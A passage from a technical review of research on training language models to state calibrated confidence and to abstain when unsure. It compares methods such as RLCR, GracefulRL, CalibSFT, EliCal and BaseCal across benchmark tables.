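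The average combines errors in opposite directions. ECE was 0.06 on trivia, where accuracy was 61%, about the same as on HotpotQA. It was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 12%, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, an easy multiple-choice set where accuracy was 91%. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, the model's average confidence was about 0.46 and 0.61 respectively. Accuracy differed by 79 percentage points between these two sets, but confidence differed by only about 15. The model had learned to rank answers within a dataset much better than to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of a whole dataset. The surface-cue hypothesis predicts this kind of anchoring to the training data, although the good ranking on unfamiliar subjects is evidence against a purely superficial cue.

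A second RLCR model, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, transferred less well. It averaged an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60 on five other datasets, while plain RLVR averaged 0.49 and 0.52. The table compares the RLCR model with a classifier trained on the same problems with a squared-error loss.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR ECE | Classifier AUROC | Classifier ECE |
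|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.0% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| HotpotQA | 48.3% | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.3% | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.1% | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, RLCR did well on both ECE and AUROC. On SimpleQA it failed on both, with an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC close to chance. The classifier had a better ECE on SimpleQA, but its AUROC of 0.49 means that its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer who used those scores to decide which answers to show would do no better than picking at random.

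Results were similar with other models. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with Qwen3-8B, AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for plain RLVR, and ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.29. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for plain RLVR, and ECE was 0.20, compared with 0.48.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, used RLCR to train one copy of Qwen3-8B on mathematics and another on programming, then tested each copy on both subjects. On mathematics problems, the programming-trained copy had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.17, almost the same as the mathematics-trained copy (0.83 and 0.16). On programming problems, the mathematics-trained copy came close to the programming-trained copy on AUROC (0.79 against 0.82), but its ECE was much higher (0.23 against 0.08). Mathematics and programming are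 closer to each other than either is to SimpleQA. In both, a model can find signs of trouble by working through the problem, but it can't work out the name of an obscure prizewinner by reasoning.

### Why RLCR might transfer

Damani and colleagues offer three conjectures about why RLCR generalizes better than the alternatives. They tested one of them in part.

According to that conjecture, writing out an analysis of possible errors lets the model reflect on its confidence. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE outside the training domain from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the plain RLVR model lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. So the analysis helps, but most of the difference between the two models remains without it. This test removed the analysis only when the model answered test questions, and a model trained without it might transfer less well.

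They also trained small classifiers to predict correctness from the models' written output. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when that output included RLCR's analysis, so the analysis contains usable information. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did equally well with or without it. All of these tests used questions like those in training, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

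Another conjecture is that the model's accuracy keeps improving during RLCR, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which makes the skill more robust. One comparison run that bears on this started from a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence, not its answers. Its AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.57 and its ECE 0.25, both worse than RLCR's. But unlike the RLCR run, it started from a model that already stated nearly 100% confidence everywhere, and that alone could explain the result.

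The remaining conjecture is that a single model can use the same internal representations for answering and for judging its answers. Damani and colleagues did not test this directly. The separate classifiers transferred worse than RLCR, as the conjecture predicts. However, a probe on the RLVR model's final-layer activations transferred worse still, with an AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.38, so access to the answering model's representations was not enough, at least for a simple linear probe.

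### Training for every level of caution

Users differ in how much risk they accept, so a developer may want a single model that can answer more or less cautiously on request. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train such a model directly. In each prompt, they instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold *t*, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The reward included a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors.

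The attempt failed because the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. The model refused too often at *t* = 0, where refusing can never help, and still gave wrong answers at *t* = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training, since the model received a different threshold with every question and never learned a coherent policy.

Their solution was to remove the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence *q* with every answer, and the system withholds the answer if *q* is below *t*. They rescaled the reward so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and a withheld answer earns 2*t* − 1, which still makes answering worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *t*. Then they averaged the reward over all thresholds. If every threshold is equally likely, the system shows the answer for a share *q* of thresholds and withholds it for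 the rest, so the average is

(2*z* − 1) × *q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*zq* − *q*².

Because *z* is either 0 or 1, this equals *z* − (*q* − *z*)², the RLCR reward. The reward is therefore the average result for users whose tolerance for error is unknown. The best policy is to state the true chance of being right, because any other number would make the system answer or abstain wrongly at some thresholds. A developer who expects mostly very bold or very cautious users can give their thresholds more weight. The result is a logarithmic score, which Wu and colleagues cut off near 0 and 1 to keep it bounded.

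One study trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA without further training. It measured calibration by smoothed expected calibration error (ECE), which replaces the bins of standard ECE with a continuous average.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After training to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
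| Critic's estimate | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved the model's ability to rank its answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models from 2025. Its error was on par with Gemini's, but Grok-4's was a third lower. The small model was still badly calibrated. Its accuracy was 6%, so an error of 0.46 implies an average confidence of around one half. If it had withheld only the answers with confidence below 0.5, it would have made the right decision on 54% of the questions, compared with 94% if it had withheld every answer.

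The critic is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict how well each response will score. On hard mathematics problems, its estimate was the best calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.06 compared with 0.18 for the stated confidence. On SimpleQA, it was much worse calibrated than the stated confidence, although its ranking was slightly better. A developer who compared the two only on mathematics would therefore have chosen the critic, even though its calibration transferred less well.

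### Does it transfer better than RLCR?

On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.70, while Damani and colleagues' mathematics-trained model had 0.52. Both were trained with the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model that had already learned to follow instructions and had an AUROC of 0.56 before calibration training. Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with an AUROC of 0.50. The training problems and the reinforcement learning algorithm were also different.

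The calibration figures are even harder to compare, because Wu and colleagues' 0.46 is a smoothed ECE and the 0.54 for RLCR is a binned one. Wu and colleagues also compared their SimpleQA result with the untrained model and not with one that had received ordinary mathematics training, so some of the improvement could come from the mathematics practice rather than the reward for confidence.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same models on the same mathematics problems with both methods and tested them on six other datasets. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.22, and behaviorally calibrated training had 0.60 and 0.31. The difference was small with Qwen2.5-7B, where RLCR had 0.54 and 0.20 and behaviorally calibrated training had 0.51 and 0.22. Their version of behavioral calibration differs somewhat from the one Wu and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, because the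 model rates each step of its reasoning and a formula combines the ratings. Still, there is no sign in these results that behavioral calibration is the better method, and its apparent advantage on SimpleQA most likely comes from the model.

In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.65 on the six datasets before any training. RLCR left this almost unchanged, though it lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.22, whereas plain RLVR reduced AUROC to 0.55. For this model, the calibration reward mainly preserved an ability to rank answers by confidence that ordinary training would have damaged. Lee and Lee's own method, which adds penalties based on the model's confidence in its reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.17.

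### Rewarding a model for giving up

A stated confidence is of limited use when a model takes a series of actions, or when nobody is there to apply a threshold. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, returned to the simpler scheme of 1 point for success, *c* for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails under this scheme. With *c* at 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to decline every training problem. A small network trained to navigate mazes always gave up when *c* was 0.3 or higher, and stopped using the fallback when *c* was 0.1. The search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* that declined almost every question probably had the same problem.

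Early in training, the model fails most problems, so declining earns more reward on average than trying. The model then declines more often, which leaves it fewer successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of outcomes other than declining. A model that declines 99.9% of the time is therefore very unlikely to start attempting problems again, even if it could now solve many of them.

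Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − *c*) × log P(correct) + *c* × log P(not wrong),

where declining counts as "not wrong". The first logarithm falls without limit as correct answers become rare, which keeps up the pressure to solve problems. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which one succeeds and 15 end in declining, and *c* is 0.4. Under the ordinary reward, the success counts 2.5 times as much as each refusal. Under GracefulRL, leaving aside a small smoothing term, it gets a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/16 = 0.625 and each refusal gets 0.4/16 = 0.025, so it counts 25 times as much.

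This also changes the best policy. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and *c* is 0.8, the ordinary reward is highest when the model always declines, while the GracefulRL objective is highest when it attempts the problem (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.1) = 22% of the time. The model therefore keeps attempting some problems that look too hard, which can reveal that it has become able to solve them.

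Arora and colleagues trained one model for five values of *c* and described the desired caution in the prompt. At *c* = 0 the prompt told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and at 0.8 to be quite careful and avoid guessing. On AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, their 4-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly at the bold setting. The most cautious setting reduced this to 8.9%, while the share of problems answered correctly fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of the answers it gave were therefore correct, up from about one in five. Across several mathematics tests, GracefulRL also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than an RLCR model that abstained below a confidence threshold.

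In GracefulRL, the model responded to a caution setting in its prompt, which Wu and colleagues could not achieve. GracefulRL used five verbal settings instead of a continuous range of numbers, and it also used a different objective. Neither team tested these changes separately, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

AIME problems resemble the training data, so Arora and colleagues also tested on AbstentionBench, which is less similar. The trained model's F1 score for abstention (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.590, so the trained model did worse than it at *c* = 0.2 and better at *c* = 0.8.

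The result shows that the caution setting affects questions about history, medicine and geography after training on mathematics alone. It is weaker evidence that the model declines the right questions. Arora and colleagues did not start from the instruct model, and a prompt that urges caution can raise abstention without any training, as Abstain-R1's prompt did in the Minecraft test. Frequent refusal can also inflate F1. If half of the questions call for abstention, a model that always declines scores 0.667.

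Arora and colleagues also trained an instruct model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine is an error and stopping before solving the puzzle is the fallback. The training puzzles took 8 steps and the test puzzles took 12. With *c* at 0.5, the model solved 77% of the test puzzles and hit a mine in 6%, compared with 67% and 17% after training without a fallback. Attaching a confidence to the final answer would not have helped in this game, because each move risks hitting a mine.

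### Giving the model more than one confidence to try

RLCR and its relatives are also limited in practice because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states, and most models start out using very few. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* examined three models and found that each gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, even though many of the responses were wrong. If a model states 0.3 once in a thousand responses and training samples 32 responses per question, 0.3 will come up for only about 3% of questions, so training can seldom reinforce it where it would earn a higher reward than 0.9.

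In an RLCR run with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved between a few confidence values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, accuracy dropped by 39% but average confidence dropped by only 10%. Fan and colleagues found the same clustering and proposed calculating confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of sampling a number. After training on programming, this method had an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics, compared with 0.17 for RLCR.

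The other remedy is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT. It works as follows.

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and grade them.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a correct response gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2.
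3. Select equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Fine-tune the model to state the target confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning only of correct ones.

Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that uses the whole range of confidence values. The paper tested this with RLCR and four other confidence rewards, training on mathematics each time. For all five rewards, this starting point lowered ECE and raised AUROC on the eight sets of general questions.

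| Reinforcement learning method | ECE without CalibSFT | ECE with CalibSFT | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ReDoubt (Bani-Harouni and colleagues' reward) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Accuracy on these questions rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points. On mathematics, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Imitation alone had made the ranking worse on general questions, so it is useful here as preparation for the reinforcement learning that follows.

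Starting with supervised training can also lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues first trained their mathematics model briefly on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Average ECE on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy dropped from 51% to 44%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line instruction to the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers there brought accuracy back to 50%, with an ECE of 0.21.

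CalibSFT also reduced the anchoring that left RLCR overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. With CalibSFT before RLCR, the correlation between the model's average confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73 across the eight general datasets and from 0.77 to 0.96 across the eight mathematics datasets. Confidence therefore still tracked accuracy less closely outside mathematics, the subject of training.

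## Choosing the signal of what the model knows

All the methods above, including RLCR and CalibSFT, estimate what a model knows by grading its answers against reference answers. A developer can also measure how often the model's sampled answers agree with each other (self-consistency), read its activations with a probe, or use the probabilities of its base model, the version before it was trained to follow instructions. Self-consistency and base-model probabilities need no reference answers, and a probe needs them only for a sample of questions. If the self-knowledge hypothesis is right, labels based on these three measures should transfer better than grades, because they are closer to a signal the model already has.

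### Learning from agreement, then from a few grades

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, argue that calibration training uses grades both to teach the model to express confidence and to align that confidence with its accuracy. Only the second purpose requires knowing the right answers, so their method, EliCal, splits the training in two. They tested it on HonestyBench, which they assembled from ten public question sets. Five supply 567,647 training questions, and the other five supply about 33,000 questions for testing transfer.

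1. The model answers each training question once with its most likely wording, then 20 more times with some randomness.
2. A larger model counts how many of the 20 answers mean the same as the first. If 14 do, the target confidence is 0.7.
3. The model learns to predict this target for all 567,647 questions.
4. Training continues on 1,000 graded questions, where the target is the share of the model's answers that are correct.

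Both stages minimize the mean squared error between the predicted confidence *ĉᵢ* and the target *cᵢ*:

L = (1/N) × Σᵢ (*ĉᵢ* − *cᵢ*)²

EliCal computes a numerical confidence with an added output head instead of having the model state it in words. The head is a single linear layer applied to the activations at the last token of the question, before the model answers. Training changes only the head and some small adapter modules, not the original weights, so the model can still answer exactly as it did before. The experiment tests whether such a readout transfers, which is an easier goal than getting a model to state a good confidence in its own text.

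The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the five held-out sets.

| Held-out set | Self-consistency only | 1,000 grades only | EliCal (both) | 567,647 grades only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| WebQuestions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| PopQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
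| All questions | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Ni and colleagues' main claim is that EliCal reaches about 98% of the fully supervised result with 0.18% of the grades. This holds on both the held-out sets and new questions from the training sets. The bottom row counts every question equally, so PopQA, with 43% of the questions, raises the average. Weighting each set equally lowers EliCal's score to 0.82 and full supervision's to 0.83, which leaves the ratio unchanged. EliCal was also better calibrated than training on 1,000 grades alone, with an ECE of 0.06 on the held-out questions compared with 0.12.

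Self-consistency alone did worse than 1,000 grades. It can mislead because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the training sets, agreement among 20 answers had an AUROC of only 0.55, and the model that learned to predict agreement scored 0.54. The 1,000 grades then raised that model's score to 0.82.

EliCal's lead over training on 1,000 grades alone doesn't prove that self-consistency is the better signal, because EliCal also trained on 567 times as many questions. When both methods had all the grades, they tied at 0.86 on the held-out sets. Those sets resemble the training data, with short free-form answers and mostly Wikipedia facts, so Ni and colleagues added MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. EliCal stayed ahead on MMLU even when both methods had all the grades. This is their best evidence that self-consistency helps with a larger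 shift, but EliCal trained on the questions twice in that comparison, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training.

The benefit also depends on the model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, EliCal scored 0.80 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.78 for sampling 20 answers and measuring their agreement, and 0.75 for training on 1,000 grades alone. Sampling beat EliCal on ComplexWebQuestions and MuSiQue. For this model, the training mostly saved the computation needed for sampling.

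The targets can be computed from only a few sampled answers. With two answers per question instead of 20, agreement between the answers was a poor guide (0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), but EliCal trained on those targets still scored 0.85. Over hundreds of thousands of questions, the noise in individual targets largely averages out.

### Separating the signal from the objective

EliCal used the same loss for grades and for self-consistency. Other comparisons change both the labels and the objective, so it is hard to tell which change improved transfer. An and Xu trained the same models on the same fill-in-the-blank questions in several ways, which provides a way to separate the two. One of their signals is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a question's sampled answers are spread across groups that share a meaning. The table gives their overall score out of 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

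| Signal | Training | Similar questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades (R-Tuning) | SFT | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Semantic entropy | SFT | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Semantic entropy | Reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Agreement with each answer, plus grades (FiSCoRe) | Reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

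Replacing grades with semantic entropy while keeping SFT made transfer slightly worse. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the TriviaQA score by 9 points and raised the other two scores by 6 to 9. Keeping semantic entropy but switching from SFT to reinforcement learning added 10 to 26 points on the new datasets with Llama and 7 to 27 with Qwen. In this experiment, the training objective affected transfer more than the signal did.

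Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, while FiSCoRe, An and Xu's own method, scores each answer separately. The model gives ten answers, each followed by "sure" or "unsure", and a smaller language model groups them by meaning. An answer in a group of at least five earns a point for "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earns a point for "unsure". If six answers are Ottawa, three are Toronto and one is Montreal, the Ottawa answers earn a point for "sure" and the other four earn a point for "unsure".

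FiSCoRe still needs reference answers because it also rewards correct answers. Without that reward, the model marked almost everything "unsure", since it could earn points by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them unsure. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of this risk in any training that rewards only consistency, and recommend combining the consistency reward with an ordinary objective.

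FiSCoRe's gain also varies by dataset. On TriviaQA, the model gave correct answers marked "sure" to 62% of all questions after training, compared with 68% answered correctly before training. Its abstaining score was 62.0, compared with 48.0 for a model that always declines. On the science questions, its abstaining score was 53.3, barely above the 51.5 for always declining, and its high overall score came mostly from continuing to answer questions it knew.

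### Activations as a filter

A probe can supply labels directly, or it can pick out the questions whose labels a developer should trust. An and colleagues combine both uses in GeoDe. They first grade the model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a linear probe to separate the correct ones from the wrong ones by their activations. The probe amounts to a flat boundary in the space of activations. For a question with activations *x*, the distance from that boundary is

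d = |*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖,

where *w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights. GeoDe applies the probe to the remaining TriviaQA questions and keeps the quarter that lie farthest from the boundary. The model then learns by SFT to give the reference answer on the "known" side and to say "I don't know" on the other. Among the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC is below 0.6, so labels there are close to guesses.

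An and colleagues also tested Probe-Tuning, an existing method that uses the probe's output but keeps every question. This comparison separates the effect of the new labels from the effect of the filter. The scores are on the same 100-point scale, and the probe reads the model's activations before the model answers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B: Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
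|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (grades) | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| GeoDe | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

Labels from the probe alone had mixed effects, but dropping the doubtful questions helped on every set. GeoDe beat R-Tuning by about five points on each new dataset with Llama, but by less than one point on two of the three with Qwen. On new TriviaQA questions, it gained about 2.7 points with both models. Cleaner labels therefore improved abstention in general, but only Llama's results suggest an extra benefit for transfer.

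Filtering may not require activations either. Another version of R-Tuning keeps only the questions that the model gets right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 60.0 on Natural Questions, against 61.6 for GeoDe and 58.7 for unfiltered R-Tuning. Filtering too strictly can lower the score, as GeoDe fell to 52.6 on Natural Questions when keeping only the farthest 6% of questions left too little data.

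GeoDe's labels describe what the model can recall from memory, so An and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to reading mistakes. They gave Llama questions together with a passage that contained the answer. GeoDe scored 61.8 when the probe used activations before the answer, below R-Tuning's 63.7, and 69.3 when it used activations after the answer. The after-answer version cut wrong answers from 29% to 9%, but it reduced correct ones from 71% to 56%.

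### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, tends to make a model overconfident. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found this in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and in Olmo they found it after SFT, after preference training and after RLVR. Their remedy leaves the assistant's answers alone and takes the confidence from the base model. The simpler version, ReEval, feeds the assistant's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model gives to its *T* tokens:

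c = (1/T) × Σₜ P_base(*yₜ* | question, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

This requires running a second model. The other version, Proj, avoids that by learning a linear map from the assistant's final-layer activations to the base model's, then applying the base model's output layer. Training the map requires questions but no grades. The success of such a simple map suggests that post-training leaves the calibration information in the activations and changes how the model uses it, as the self-knowledge hypothesis predicts.

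The usual alternative, temperature scaling, does need a graded dataset. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, and chooses that number so that confidence matches accuracy on that dataset. The table gives ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
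| Assistant's own probabilities | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Tan and colleagues then trained Proj and temperature scaling on one dataset and tested them on another, using the four datasets other than MMLU. Moving to a new dataset left Proj's average ECE almost unchanged (it improved by 0.0005) but worsened temperature scaling's by 0.089. Temperature scaling fits its training set's accuracy level, which differs between datasets, while Proj never learns one.

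Calibration error can change little under transfer and still be large. Temperature scaling had an average ECE of 0.06 on the four sets when it trained on the matching data, so an increase of 0.089 would bring it to about 0.15. Proj's average was already 0.20 before transfer. On these figures, temperature scaling remained better calibrated than Proj even after transfer.

ECE also doesn't measure how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Ni and colleagues found that two methods based on temperature scaling had a low ECE on their held-out sets (0.07 and 0.11) but an AUROC of only 0.64 and 0.71, because they mostly lowered all confidences together. BaseCal doesn't report AUROC, but on MMLU, ReEval had a Brier score of 0.15 and temperature scaling 0.20, with nearly the same ECE. The base model's confidence therefore probably separated right from wrong answers better. BaseCal could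 be used to rank answers, and a few graded questions from the new domain could correct the overall level of confidence. It requires the base model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely release.

### Faithful to the model or to the facts

Calibration in the sense used so far compares a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its answers. Faithful calibration instead compares it with self-consistency, or how often the model gives the same answer across samples. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 samples and states 95% confidence in Sydney, that confidence is faithful to the model's own uncertainty even though the answer is wrong.

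Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained mainly for faithfulness. Their models write a confidence after each sentence, and the main reward depends on how close it comes to the agreement among sampled responses. Smaller rewards cover correctness, calibration against the facts, and format. The model also predicts what share of its confidences are faithful. If it predicts F_pred and the true share is F_gold, its self-assessment scores

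Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)².

For responses with above-average faithfulness, the training multiplies their faithfulness advantage by 1 + Z, so it most strongly reinforces those that the model also judged accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. The table gives their faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Plain RL | With feedback | Qwen3-8B: before | Plain RL | With feedback |
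|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| MATH | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Average of all ten | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Faithfulness transferred from factual questions to competition mathematics with almost no loss. With Qwen3-8B, this transfer depended on the feedback, since plain reinforcement learning improved PopQA but not MATH. Training on word problems, questions about hallucination or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 to 0.81. Before the reinforcement learning, SFT had taught the models the output format and suitable lengths for different tasks, so PopQA was not their only training.

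Faithfulness has an advantage in transfer, because the model's own samples define the target in every domain. However, agreement among the samples indicates a correct answer more reliably in some domains than in others. In Ni and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agreement had an ECE of 0.04 on TriviaQA but 0.31 on SQuAD and 0.29 on PopQA. A perfectly faithful model would state this agreement as its confidence, so it would be well calibrated on TriviaQA and badly miscalibrated on the other two.

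Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score, but it compares correctness with the agreement among samples, not with the stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For Llama the score was 0.26 with feedback and 0.20 with plain reinforcement learning, so agreement among samples predicted correctness less well in the more faithful model. A developer who wants to withhold wrong answers would still need graded questions to make the faithful confidences accurate.

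### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

Self-consistency, probes and base-model probabilities all come from the model itself, but they may still reflect only how hard a question is for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, argue that stated confidence reflects only this general difficulty. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six tests of facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and compared the yes-or-no replies with the models' results.

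The first analysis measured how much the models' confidence had in common. Some models answer yes far more readily than others, and this hides their agreement about which questions are hard. The analysis therefore assumed that each reply depends on whether a hidden continuous signal exceeds the model's own threshold, and estimated the correlation between these signals for every pair of models. On SQuAD, with the Wikipedia passages removed so that the models had to rely on memory, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation. The models largely ranked the questions alike but differed in their thresholds.

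Moran and Whiting next tested whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge specific to that model. If it does, model A should do better than model B on questions that A predicts it can answer and B predicts it can't. They measured this relation with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, and the relation disappeared among pairs of models with similar overall accuracy.

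Mathematics was an apparent exception, where the average was 0.072 and the effect persisted among equally accurate models. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether it could solve a problem, the reasoning model often solved it and reported the result. This gives a useful confidence estimate, but Moran and Whiting don't count it as self-knowledge.

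Other models' judgments often predicted whether a model's answer was correct better than the model's own judgment did. Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per test for the yes-or-no judgment 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a confidence. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence in its own answers had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average judgment of all the models. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.73 and 0.75.

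If confidence mostly tracks shared difficulty, training should transfer to new subjects where hard questions look hard to any model. It should fail on questions that look routine but require a fact the particular model lacks. Moran and Whiting's results suggest this pattern. The shared confidence factor had a correlation of 0.59 with the shared performance factor over all SQuAD questions. The correlation was only 0.23 among questions that divided the models, defined as those where between 10% and 90% of models said yes and between 10% and 90% answered correctly. An and colleagues found a related pattern with unanswerable questions. Their GeoDe version of Qwen3-8B declined 95% of questions about invented entities, which look unfamiliar, but only 68% of questions with false premises about familiar things.

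There are several reasons to doubt the broader conclusion. A yes-or-no reply discards degrees of confidence, as Moran and Whiting acknowledge, and removing the SQuAD passages may have left some questions ambiguous. Excluding the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both factors, which lowers the correlation even if the underlying relation is unchanged. The shared signal also isn't necessarily superficial. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the SQuAD questions had an AUROC of 0.50 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.54 for Claude 3 Haiku's, far below the AUROC of the models' shared judgment. Models may agree because they detect which facts are rarely written about, and that ability could transfer well beyond the training questions.

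Moran and Whiting also tested models without calibration training. The self-knowledge hypothesis predicts weak results before such training, so their results don't refute it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) addresses this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This may have been because Qwen knew more and could check Llama's answers, so the researchers also had the models predict from the questions alone. They still found little sign of privileged self-knowledge.

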